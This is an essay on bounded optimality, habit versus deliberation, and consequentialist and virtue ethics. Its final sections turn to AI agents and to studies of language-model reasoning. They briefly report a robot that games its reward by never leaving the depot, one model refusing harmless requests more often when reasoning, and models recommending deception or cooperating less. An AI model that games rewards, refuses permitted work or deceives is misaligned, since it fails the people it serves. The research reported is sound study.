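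In this model, someone's behaviour can be improved in two ways. A driver who leaves a longer gap behind the car in front gives herself more time to think, which raises β. A driver who takes a braking course changes her default probabilities, p₀. In the half-second after a bicycle appears, β is close to 0, so her response depends almost entirely on p₀. If her default probability of the right response is 0.1, she will get it right about one time in ten, however much she cares about the result. Practice could raise that probability to 0.9 without making her think any faster.

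The model also fits the finding that people under time pressure fall back on heavily practised responses. If practice has reduced the default probability of a new response to 0.001, a β of 5 raises it only to about 0.13. But β alone doesn't explain why people in a hurry find it easier to hold back an old response than to replace it. To explain that, the model would need different defaults or utilities for the two tasks.

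That flexibility is a weakness because, for any pattern of choices in which every act sometimes happens, one can find defaults that make the formula fit, whatever the utilities are. The model therefore makes predictions only if someone measures the defaults separately, for instance by first testing people when they have almost no time to respond. Ortega and colleagues also assume that a single parameter, β, can represent every limit on thinking. A tired driver and a driver who is too close to the car ahead might then have the same β, even though the first needs sleep and the second needs to drop back.

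### Whether people have the best habits they could have

Psychologists and economists have used these ideas to explain why people have the habits they do. For example, a commuter who takes the same route every morning may be reasonable to ignore a free traffic report, because reading it takes effort. Suppose that effort is equivalent to losing 20 seconds a day, and the report would save her five minutes once every 20 days. She would lose 20 seconds a day to save an average of 15. Psychologists call a mental strategy *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of the brain's limited time and capacity.

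Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, applied bounded optimality to the popular division between fast and slow thinking. They asked why a mind would have two systems instead of one or many. A mind with more systems can better match its method to the problem, but choosing among them takes more effort. In their models, the best number depends on how varied the problems are and how hard it is to choose a system, and one fast system plus one slow one can be the best compromise. This fits well with the idea that the brain gives control to habit when habit is the more reliable guide, but it addresses the separate question of why the brain would have more than one system.

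Explanations like this are easy to overuse, because one can always say that a bad habit persists because changing it takes more mental effort than it seems to. The commuter might be saving attention, or she might have chosen her route ten years ago, before the new bridge opened, and not thought about it since. To tell which, one would have to measure the effort of checking independently, or make the consequences of being late more serious and see whether she starts to check. If she would lose her job by being late and still ignored the report, resource rationality would be a poor explanation.

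### Who does the optimising

The regress began because the agent had to decide how much to think. Under bounded optimality, a designer makes that decision instead, but the designer's time is limited too. The driving instructor has to decide how long to spend comparing programs, and nobody has chosen a bounded-optimal program for her to use in making that decision.

Part of the answer is that the instructor's thinking costs much less, because she can spread the cost over many emergencies. If she spends $5,000 worth of time comparing the three programs and then teaches 1,000 drivers, the comparison costs $5 per driver, and no driver has to make it in the second before a collision. The regress is hopeless for the driver because each further thought uses up the time needed for acting, whereas the instructor loses only an afternoon.

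This doesn't end the regress, since the instructor still has to stop somewhere and can't prove she has picked the best moment. Ortega and colleagues offer an account that doesn't require such a proof, in which the agent tries to do as well as possible until time runs out at a moment she can't foresee. An observer can describe her as if she had weighed the benefits and drawbacks of thinking, although she never did. This seems right as a description of how thinking ends, but it doesn't tell the instructor whether to spend another afternoon on the problem.

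Most people have no designer. Evolution gave them some reflexes, and they picked up many of their habits by repetition. A person can choose to practise braking or to stop checking her phone at dinner, but she can't choose a new program for her whole brain. She would therefore use bounded optimality mostly to compare a few changes she could make.

### When the environment is unknown

The formula for bounded optimality requires someone to supply p(E), the probability of each environment. The driver's numbers were based on braking being right 95% of the time. If the true figure where she lives is 30%, she has trained the wrong reflex.

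Russell and Subramanian show that an agent can learn some of this from experience. Suppose a learning method finds responses whose value is within 0.02 of the best available, and its estimates of how good they are can be wrong by up to 0.01. Their theorem says that the resulting program will then fall short of the best one by at most

0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04

That is a useful guarantee for a letter sorter. It isn't much use to an instructor choosing between programs that differ by 0.01.

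The theorem also requires the environment to stay the same while the agent learns, which Russell and Subramanian admit is too restrictive. Learning can itself change what the agent will face. For example, a driver who trusts her new reflexes may drive faster and then face emergencies that leave her less time to react than the ones she trained for.

Not knowing the deadline is a much smaller problem than not knowing the environment. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that finds the best result it can in one second, then starts again and finds the best it can in two seconds, then four, then eight, keeping its best result so far. On a machine four times as fast, this program is at least as good at every moment as one designed by someone who knew how likely each deadline was. The run that matches the other program's result is less than twice as long as it needs to be, and all the runs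 up to and including it take less than twice as long as that run alone, so the total is less than four times the time needed.

A computer owner can sometimes buy a machine that is four times as fast, but the driver has no such option, and even the computer owner has to know which results are good. No amount of speed helps with Chapman's hippopotamus, because nobody gave it a probability. A designer can at most allow for surprises in general, perhaps by making the first response easy to undo. Braking gently is easier to undo than swerving, and a designer who admits that her list of emergencies is incomplete should give that some weight.

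### A standard nobody can compute

Finding the best program for a machine can be hopeless, even though bounded optimality is meant to be more realistic than perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of programs that could fit in it has about 20 million digits, and they don't know which one is best. They do know that a best program exists and that the machine could run it, whereas no one knows whether the machine could play perfectly. But this isn't much help to someone who has to write the program.

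The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* connects this kind of problem with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which suggests that people aren't obliged to do what they can't do. Some philosophers regard human limits as irrelevant to what rationality requires. Others change the standard to allow for the limits, or use them to argue that people can't meet it. Bounded optimality is an attempt to change the standard so that it requires only a program the agent can run. It doesn't require that anybody can find that program, so the principle is still a problem for anyone who says that a designer *ought* to build the best one.

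Russell and Subramanian partly avoid the problem by relaxing their demand. Roughly, they count a program as good enough if, in complicated environments, it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. Computer scientists already judge ordinary algorithms this way, caring much more about how the running time grows than about whether it doubles. The relaxed standard makes proofs easier, but a program that meets it may still be too slow in practice, like a driver who could avoid a crash only if she reacted twice as fast.

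The instructor can reject thinking first, at 50%, in favour of braking at once, at 86.5%, without knowing what the best possible driver would do. Comparing only the programs she has thought of will still rule out many bad ones. She can't learn from this how long to keep looking for better ones, and for that she may have to do what the man did with the flats and settle on a level that is good enough.

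## Moral theories that judge habits and character by their results

*Act utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is whichever available act would bring about the most happiness. Critics often object that nobody could live by it, because people seldom have time to work out what would make everyone happiest, and those who try may do more harm than people who simply keep their promises. Moral philosophers who defend the view distinguish the standard for judging an act from what a person should think about when acting. Similarly, a driving instructor can judge her lessons by how many collisions they prevent without wanting her pupils to think about collision rates when they should be braking.

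### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

Bales (1971) answered in *Act-utilitarianism* that people who make such complaints confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. The winning bet in a horse race is the one on the horse that comes first, but "back the horse that will come first" is useless advice. Similarly, act utilitarianism could be correct about what makes an act right even if people who tried to apply it did badly.

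This defends the theory but leaves its followers without a procedure for deciding what to do. The question of which procedure to use also arises for *consequentialists* in general, who judge acts by their results but needn't think that happiness is the only result that matters. Toby Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Action*, starts from the classical utilitarians' answer, which is to use whichever procedure has the best results. Hooker writes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a procedure that consists mostly of following rules.

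R. M. Hare's version, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), has two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have absorbed, such as "don't lie", and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they use consequences to work out which principles to absorb, and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no biases, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could manage only the intuitive kind. Real people are a bit of both, so they have to judge when to switch. Self-interest can bias that judgement, since a man who wants to lie to his wife, for example, will easily persuade himself that his case is complicated enough for critical thinking.

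Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups Hare with Peter Railton because both separate the standard for judging acts from the way people should decide. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", committed to living the life with the best results but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton compares him with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a coach's advice, the player learns to love the game for its own sake and starts to win. He still wants to win, and would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked, but he no longer thinks about winning during a match.

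In some of Railton's examples, getting the best result in an emergency requires acting too quickly to deliberate, so a sophisticated consequentialist has reason to train himself to respond at once. In others, deliberating does harm even when there is plenty of time. A timid employee knows that if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, he won't ask. A man who keeps wondering how to behave at a party will behave awkwardly.

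The best decision procedure might leave out consequences altogether. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless everyone follows Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton doesn't think this would refute consequentialism, since the conversion would still be right because of its results.

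Some philosophers object that people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly. Railton answers that this assumes consequentialism is false, since teaching a theory is an act with consequences. He imagines a demon who punishes people unless they adopt Kantian morality, which would give consequentialists reason to convert and even to erase their old theory from memory. His position is consistent, but if the demon went away, nobody would remember why they had become Kantians or know that they could now stop.

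### The wrong act from the best character

Railton accepts that a man who trains himself to help quickly in emergencies will sometimes make a mistake he would have noticed if he had stopped to think. Nobody can train himself to act quickly in exactly the cases where speed is best. The training is still worthwhile if the man would do worse without it.

In that example, the man makes a mistake because he is in a hurry. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) describes someone who has plenty of time and knows what he is doing. Jack loves art and is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day. He will therefore miss dinner, spend hours driving in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. By the time he reaches the carvings on the choir screen, he isn't enjoying them enough to make up for the delay.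 He knows this, but he keeps looking because he wants to see everything.

Suppose Jack's day at the cathedral is worth 100 to him, minus 15 for the trouble he causes himself by staying too long. If he cared more about getting the best results, he would leave on time, but he would enjoy the cathedral much less, say 60. His enthusiasm is therefore the better motive for him to have, because it gets him 85 instead of 60. He would get 100 if he had the same enthusiasm and left on time, but his enthusiasm makes him stay too long.

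Adams uses the name *motive utilitarianism* for the view that one pattern of motives is morally better than another if it is more useful to have. By this standard Jack's motives are right, although they lead him to do things that act utilitarians would call wrong. The conflict arises because his enjoyment comes from his enthusiasm, not from looking at the choir screen. If he had to look at the screen to enjoy the rest of the cathedral, an act utilitarian could count that enjoyment as a result of looking at it, and there would be no conflict.

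Jack might care intensely about both the cathedral and the results, but Adams thinks that anyone so intent on maximising utility would enjoy life less. He offers no evidence for this, though most people who have travelled with someone obsessed with the schedule will find it plausible.

Another reply is that Jack can't be wrong to stay if he was right to become the kind of person who stays. Adams imagines that Jack used to be too conscientious and took a course in "capriciousness training". Staying at the screen might then be an unavoidable part of his decision to take the course, just as hitting the ground is part of jumping out of a burning building. Adams answers that someone who has jumped can't avoid hitting the ground, whereas Jack can leave whenever he wants. Jack is like Joe when the pill only makes Joe stubborn, rather than when it makes him faint, so we can judge Jack's choice to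 stay separately from his choice to take the course.

In Railton's example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and see each other every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton supposes that Juan knows this would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt, and that he could stay at home if he tried. So Juan does the wrong thing. But he may still have the best character he could have, because if he were less devoted to Linda he might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

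Parfit calls this kind of case *blameless wrongdoing*. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a woman called Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Her act is wrong by consequentialist standards, but she acts out of love for her child, and it would be wrong for her to make herself lose that love. Parfit's verdict that she is blameless is convincing if the benefits are modest. If a stranger died because Clare stopped to buy her child an ice cream, most people would blame her, since a parent can love a child without a motive that strong.

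Railton and Parfit both deny that an act is right just because it comes from the best disposition. Calling it right for that reason would extend Gauthier's argument about rational acts to morality. Railton does allow that Juan's extra trip to see Linda might not be wrong if staying at home even once would destroy his devotion to her, since that loss would be a result of staying at home.

Adams is less willing to call such acts wrong. If it is best for Jack not to care about an extra half-hour at the choir screen, spending it there can hardly be a serious moral failing. Adams suggests that people have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would object to shoplifting, even when it does little harm, but not to lingering in a cathedral. Railton rejects this because the most useful conscience might sometimes demand an act with worse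 results. But when he calls Juan's trip "not right", he means only that Juan could have done something better. So he and Adams disagree less about Jack and Juan than about how serious a failing must be to count as wrong.

### Judging everything by its results

Jack's course might suggest that judging motives is only a way of deciding which ones to cultivate. Adams denies this with the example of Martha, who always tries to get the best results. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she cared more about particular things, such as music or gardening. She keeps trying to develop such interests but never succeeds, while Mary has always had them. Martha has done the best she could at every point, but a motive utilitarian would still have reason to say that Mary has lived better.

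In *Global Consequentialism*, Pettit and Smith (2000) apply the same test to everything, including eye colours and climates. The right act, motive, rule or habit is the best one available.

This makes it possible to judge a reflex that nobody chose. If the driver couldn't help braking for the bicycle, the accident investigator has no options to compare, but he can compare the reflexes she might have had, and he may conclude that braking in a straight line was the right one. He has to decide which reflexes were available to her. If he includes only those she could have acquired by training, he is close to judging her decision about the braking course. He could also include those she could have had only with faster nerves, but then she can't use his verdict, even if it is true.

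Global consequentialists also seem to make demands that nobody can meet at the same time. Jack should be enthusiastic, and he should leave the choir screen, but anyone as enthusiastic as Jack would stay. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the theory against this "inconsistency objection", which she describes as the most common one. She also thinks that most consequentialists, past and present, have believed something like it.

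The verdicts on Jack don't contradict each other, because one is about his motives and the other is about his act. They also needn't imply conflicting advice. Before the trip he can still influence his motives, so he should take the course. At the choir screen it is too late for that, so he should leave. He probably won't, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. The philosopher Fred Feldman has tried to remove the conflict by taking a stricter view of which alternatives a person has. But a view strict enough to excuse Jack could easily excuse anyone who badly wants to do the wrong thing.

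McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, objects on different grounds. He thinks consequentialist claims about motives and character are most plausible as claims about what people have reason to do. He finds the theory implausible for moral ideas about what people have reason to feel. Suppose a dictator will release a hundred prisoners if you admire him. You have an excellent reason to try to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. Similarly, a consequentialist can say that a ruthless character is useful in some job, but it doesn't follow that anyone should admire it.

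### Whether good character is only a means

Virtue ethicists, including Lele, think that character matters for more than its results. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If the man has to consider whether morality permits him to save her, he has had "one thought too many". In Michael Stocker's example, a friend visits you in hospital, and you are touched until you learn that he came out of duty, or because he thought the visit would do the most good.

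A consequentialist can agree that the friend should have visited out of affection, since patients prefer visitors who like them. But a virtue ethicist sees affection for one's friends as part of living well, not just a way to cheer them up.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas compares a virtue to a practical skill, such as playing the piano. A beginner copies her teacher, but she has to understand what she is copying and want to improve. Eventually she can play pieces the teacher never showed her. An expert doesn't think about where to put each finger, yet she still responds to the music as she plays. Annas contrasts this with a routine, such as driving the same way to work every day.

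On this view, honesty is a skill, unlike the driver's habit of reaching for a clutch that isn't there. A LessWrong reader gave the example of an honest person who tells people the correct time without thinking of lying, but lies when Nazis come to the door asking about the Jews in her attic. A skill would let her act quickly and still take account of who is asking, whereas a habit in the strict sense might make her blurt out the truth.

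On Annas's account, a good disposition is therefore less likely to lead to a bad act, but it still can. When Juan goes to see Linda, he fully understands the situation and isn't following a routine, yet he does what Railton considers wrong. A virtue ethicist would probably say that he did the right thing.

Consequentialists can accept most of what Annas says, since a flexible skill is more useful than a rigid habit. They can also treat character as valuable in itself. Railton's list of things valuable in themselves includes knowledge, autonomy and solidarity as well as happiness. Consequentialists and virtue ethicists still disagree about whether to produce as much good character as possible. Suppose a teacher could make five pupils kinder by humiliating a sixth. If kindness is a good to be maximized, she has a reason to do it. A virtue ethicist would answer that a kind teacher wouldn't humiliate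 the child, however many others became kinder as a result.

Juan, the agent in Railton's example, loves Linda for her own sake, but he would seek a different sort of life if he thought this one was morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this disposition makes him a poor friend even if he never calculates. Railton had pointed out that people's commitments often depend on moral character, and that this doesn't make the commitments shallow. A woman can love her husband and still leave him if he turns out to be a murderer.

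The objection would be strong if Juan were ready to leave Linda for any small gain to the world. But a person so ready to leave would probably not have the best character, for the reasons Railton gives. The more firmly Juan is attached to Linda, the less his disposition differs from ordinary loyalty.

*The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, describes another reply, in which a utilitarian's care for everyone includes caring directly about each particular person. He therefore doesn't have to treat his wife as a means to an abstract "greater good". This makes him sound less cold, but if he cares just as directly about the stranger, he still needs a reason to save his wife first.

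### An expected-value calculation for virtues

Wedgwood's *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* combines morality with expected value by starting from the virtues of acts, such as how just, beneficent or prudent they are, whereas most such attempts start from the value of outcomes. Wedgwood assumes that acts have these virtues in degrees and that we can compare the differences in degree, so that one act might be only slightly less just than a second but much less just than a third.

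For convenience he measures vices. The best available act by the standard of justice scores 0 for injustice, and the others score more the further they fall short. An act's expected overall vice is

OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ × Vᵢ(A, w) × P(w | A)

where Vᵢ(A, w) is how much of vice *i* the act has if the world is *w*, P(w | A) is the probability of that world if the agent does the act, and αᵢ is how much weight the vice gets. The agent has most reason to do the act with the lowest total.

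In a case from the philosopher Seth Lazar, Alice can survive a deadly attack only by killing Bill, a business competitor, and using his body as a shield. She is 90% sure that Bill ordered the attack. Killing him is not unjust if he ordered it, but seriously unjust if he didn't. Letting herself die is imprudent either way.

| | Bill is guilty (90%) | Bill is innocent (10%) | Expected vice |
|---|---|---|---|
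| **Kill Bill** | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| **Refuse and die** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

So Alice has most reason to kill Bill. A simpler theory, that she should minimise the expected wrongness of her act, would require her to die, because refusing to kill him is certain not to be wrong. People who defend themselves are rarely certain of the facts, so that theory would forbid nearly all self-defence. Wedgwood also allows that a saintly Alice could give justice more weight and prudence less. She might then have most reason to refuse, but killing Bill would still not be wrong, because a less saintly weighting is also reasonable.

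The example is less reassuring with a different probability. If Alice is 90% sure that Bill is *innocent*, killing him has an expected vice of 9, which is still lower than the alternative's 10. On these scores, she has most reason to kill him unless she is certain of his innocence. Wedgwood could avoid this by giving a higher score to killing an innocent person. With a score of 50 instead of 10, she should kill Bill only if the chance that he is innocent is below 20%. But the formula doesn't determine whether the score should be 10 or 50. Wedgwood assumes there are limits on reasonable weightings but doesn't work out what they are.

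Wedgwood's theory differs from ordinary consequentialism in what it values. Suppose a woman could prevent a man from killing one stranger by killing another stranger herself. One innocent person dies either way, so the outcomes are equally bad from an impartial point of view. On Wedgwood's account, she can still have most reason not to kill, because killing would make her own act unjust.

Wedgwood calls this virtue ethics, but he ranks acts rather than people's characters. He distinguishes an act that happens to be just from one that comes from a just disposition, and he is inclined to explain what is permissible using only the first kind of justice. Someone who agrees with Annas will think Wedgwood has left out the skill. The formula also requires a list of available acts, so, like ordinary decision theory, it doesn't apply to a reflex the driver can't control.

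### Virtue among rationalists and effective altruists

Will Newsome's LessWrong post *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists* (2010) recommended virtue ethics on practical grounds. Newsome argued that people can't calculate much, and that a virtue saves them from following a long rulebook or thinking fifteen steps ahead before choosing which milk to buy. Virtues can also motivate people; someone who thinks of herself as organised may find it easier to answer all her emails. Newsome invited readers to try being virtue ethicists for a week.

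One reader asked whether Newsome's view was just indirect consequentialism, and another pointed out that consequentialists had been recommending good dispositions since John Stuart Mill. A third thought "virtue psychology" would be a better name, because the virtues in Newsome's examples affected how people motivated themselves, not what they thought they should do. These readers seem right, because Newsome recommends virtues for their results, whereas Annas would think that someone who valued honesty only for its results had missed the point of it.

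Another reader tested the difference with a dilemma in which you could save the world only by becoming a vengeful, merciless and greedy gangster. Someone might refuse because she distrusts any calculation that leads to this conclusion, or because a greedy gangster would probably spend the money on mansions instead of saving the world. Both are consequentialist reasons. She is a virtue ethicist in the stronger sense only if she would still object when neither reason applied.

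Another suggestion in the discussion was that virtue ethics is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that humans can use. An honest person, like a follower of UDT, may do something that makes things worse in a particular case because it is part of a good general policy. But a follower of UDT is supposed to work out the best policy and then act on it. Virtue is closer to the driver's training in this respect, because an honest person has spent years acquiring the disposition and may tell the truth before she has thought about policies at all.

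Gentzel and Hoskin discuss training directly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Effective altruists* use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and their movement overlaps with the rationalist community. Gentzel and Hoskin accept that nobody could work out an answer to the trolley problem while a trolley was approaching. They conclude that people should do their moral thinking in advance and turn it into fast habits, which would improve their "ethical reaction time". They borrow the military idea that people go through a loop of observing, orienting themselves, deciding and acting, and gain an advantage by completing it faster than their opponents.

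Most of the examples added at readers' request involve situations that leave plenty of time to think. In 2015, policy students at the University of Maryland offered free research to effective altruist organisations, but none sent the required proposal of less than a page within a month. A manager with a month to reply can do so without a reflex, by reading her email and setting aside an hour. The best of the added examples is the bystander effect, in which everyone waits for somebody else to help. Someone who has decided in advance to be the first to call an ambulance may well act sooner, but, as with any if-then plan, only if she recognises the emergency.

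One reader asked what made these reactions ethical rather than merely quick. The authors answered that people must be looking for chances to do good to notice them in time. That is reasonable, but it makes attention more important than speed. They also warn that someone who reacts quickly may make an irreversible mistake.

Effective altruists returned to the subject of virtue in late 2022, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. In messages to a journalist, he described his talk about ethics as "mostly a front", though he later said he had been exaggerating. On 1 December, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that virtue ethicists would not be surprised, because people who analyse every moral choice stop feeling much about any of them, and ethics can then start to look like a game. The contributor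 guessed that this coldness affected 5% to 20% of people in the effective altruist and rationalist communities.

The contributor supported the claim partly with psychological research suggesting that people are less satisfied with a choice after deliberating about it too much. But being less satisfied with a choice is very different from moral nihilism. One reader asked whether any virtue ethicist had predicted Bankman-Fried's remarks. Another said that the effective altruists he knew were warm towards their friends and families.

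In response, the contributor predicted that people more involved in the two communities would show more of a maximising mindset, more inner conflict and less emotional attachment to their decisions. The prediction was testable, which made it a fair answer to the charge of hindsight. But even if it came true, it wouldn't show that calculating had made anyone cold, because people who were already detached may be more likely to join.

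Bankman-Fried is also a poor test of the theory. The contributor was willing to suppose that he had been negligent, not dishonest, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Bankman-Fried's remarks may show that he never cared much about ethics, rather than that he reasoned himself out of caring. One reader replied more usefully that intuition and explicit reasoning make different mistakes, so people should use each to check the other. Another guessed that there would have been less fraud if Bankman-Fried had asked senior effective altruists about what he was doing, but his willingness to ask would have depended partly on his character.

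## Designing artificial agents that act without deliberating

A person has to change her habits gradually, but an engineer can choose how a machine will behave before it exists. A robot that delivers parcels along pavements, for example, will meet bicycles, dogs and plastic bags, often with too little time to compare responses. Because the robot has no options at those moments, the engineer has to choose its responses in advance. She can write several policies, test each one on a million simulated hazards and install the one that does best. This is bounded optimality applied to the few programs she has thought of.

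An engineer also avoids some of the difficulties that people have in acquiring useful dispositions. People struggle to form the intention to drink the toxin in Kavka's toxin puzzle, but she could build a robot that would drink it. If a robot can't compare responses when a threat arrives, nobody can call what it does irrational, just as nobody could call Joe's fainting irrational.

Once a machine has solved a problem, it can reuse the solution almost instantly, however long the solution took to find. But as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out, this works only if exactly the same problem recurs. A robot on a pavement rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so the engineer needs a policy that works in situations slightly different from those she tested. Her mistakes also matter more than a driver's, because many robots can share one policy. A driver who trains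 herself to brake for plastic bags endangers the people behind one car, whereas ten thousand robots with the same policy will all stop when the wind blows bags into their paths.

### Training a policy by its results

Nobody could write a response for every hazard by hand, so engineers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual objective. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the robot's policy, the aim is to find the θ that maximises

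J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the situation at step *t*, aₜ is the robot's response, and *r* is the reward for it. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen if the robot follows the policy. The formula gives the expected utility of a whole policy rather than a single act, and the engineer supplies the utilities.

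The robot doesn't have to calculate J. In one common method, it responds at random according to its current probabilities, and after each response the training program makes this change:

new θ = old θ + α × R × slope

R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the change. The slope is how quickly the logarithm of that response's probability rises as θ rises. The change therefore makes a rewarded response more likely and a punished one less likely.

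Suppose the robot can only brake or swerve, and a single number θ sets its probability of braking at p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts with θ = 0, so it brakes half the time. The reward is 1 for avoiding a collision and −1 for colliding, and α is 1. The slope is 1 − p when the robot brakes and −p when it swerves.

It brakes and avoids a bicycle: θ = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so p = 62%

It swerves and hits a dog: θ = 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.62) = 1.12, so p = 75%

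After two incidents the robot is much more likely to brake, although it has never estimated what braking is worth or compared it with swerving.

The method works because the changes average out in the right direction. Suppose braking always earns 1 and swerving always earns −1. The robot brakes with probability p, so the average change is

p × (1 − p) × 1 + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−1) = 2p(1 − p)

The expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the rate at which it rises with θ is also 2p(1 − p). So the training program pushes θ towards a higher expected reward without anyone calculating it.

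θ stops changing when the engineer ends the training. If she later prefers that the robot swerve, it will still brake, so its braking is a habit in the strict sense, like that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets that have been spoiled.

J also averages only over what the robot meets during training, so hazards that never came up don't affect the result. And the robot learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the engineer wanted. If she rewards it only for avoiding collisions, it can score very well by never leaving the depot. Ghasemi and Crowley warn more generally that combining several moral concerns into one number can hide the trade-offs between them.

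### When the comparing happens

Designers can have someone compare an agent's options while writing its program, have a machine compare them during training, or leave some of the comparing until it has to act.

Agre and Chapman took the first approach in the 1980s with Pengi, a program that played an arcade game in which a penguin kicks ice blocks at bees. Pengi made no plans and kept no full model of the board. It identified things by their role in its current activity, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and fairly simple rules linked what it registered to its next move. Around the same time Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots in layers. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but when it didn't, the robot still avoided obstacles. This resembles the driver who brakes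 at once and thinks afterwards. These machines were quick and robust, but programmers had to devise their rules.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, needed no such rules. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program explored where they might lead. Training then adjusted the network so that its first suggestions came closer to the search's results, which in turn improved the next search. Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the earlier program that had beaten the European champion. With search, its rating was 5,185. Training had turned much deliberation into something like a reflex, but the program still played far better when it could look ahead.

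DeepMind later trained a network to imitate a strong chess program's evaluations, and it played fast games at grandmaster level without searching. One of its main weaknesses was indecisive play when it was far ahead. If nearly every move is rated as certain to win, a player that never looks ahead has no basis for choosing the moves that win sooner.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text a fragment at a time, and a user or developer can often choose whether a model answers at once or writes out some reasoning first. This reasoning looks like deliberation. Researchers can test whether it also works like deliberation by giving the same model the same question in both modes and comparing the answers.

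### Does written reasoning change the answer?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared how well models in the two modes refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They gave 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests to four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For each request they collected 32 answers with reasoning and 32 without, and used four other AI models to judge which answers were refusals.

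The majority result was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Reasoning didn't make any of the models better at both tasks. Three became more willing to help, including with harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse, including when the request was harmless.

To see when the outcome was settled, the researchers also used a model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse. Their predictions were 76% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order before she opens the menu, but the customer would still choose something else if her usual dish weren't on it.

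A second experiment is harder to explain away. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and collected eight answers from each. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where *q* is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value when 95% of the answers agree. Models sometimes wrote a sentence leaning towards refusal and then one leaning towards helping, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was already at least 95% certain.

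These results may understate what reasoning does, because switching it off doesn't always stop it. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with reasoning switched on, and still wrote 4,062 with it switched off. The models that Ri and colleagues tested are also small by current standards, and the effect of reasoning seems to depend on size. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen-3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.45% of requests that break the company's rules without extended reasoning and 99.06% with it, which leaves little room for reasoning to help.

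Reasoning has a clearer effect on advice about honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a teammate's analysis, when telling the truth will lose you a raise, which they varied from $1,000 to $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Their advice generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. Deliberation seems to have the opposite effect on people, since experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that time pressure made them more honest.

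Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models had found good arguments for honesty. They removed the conclusions from one model's reasoning and asked another model to predict them. The second model was right about 97% of the time when the conclusion was honest but only 53% of the time, about chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording a dilemma or running it again also changed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. The researchers suggest that honesty is the models' more stable default, and that writing any long passage tends to move them away from a less stable answer. If so, a designer who wants honest advice is relying on the default as much as on the reasoning. The study measured only what models recommended, and a model that recommends honesty might still behave dishonestly when it has a task to complete.

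Language models cooperated less in a money-sharing game when they reasoned before choosing. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put each model in a group of four players, who could each keep some money or put it into a shared pot. The pot was doubled and split equally, so a player got back only half of what she put in, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99% of trials without extended reasoning and 93% with it.

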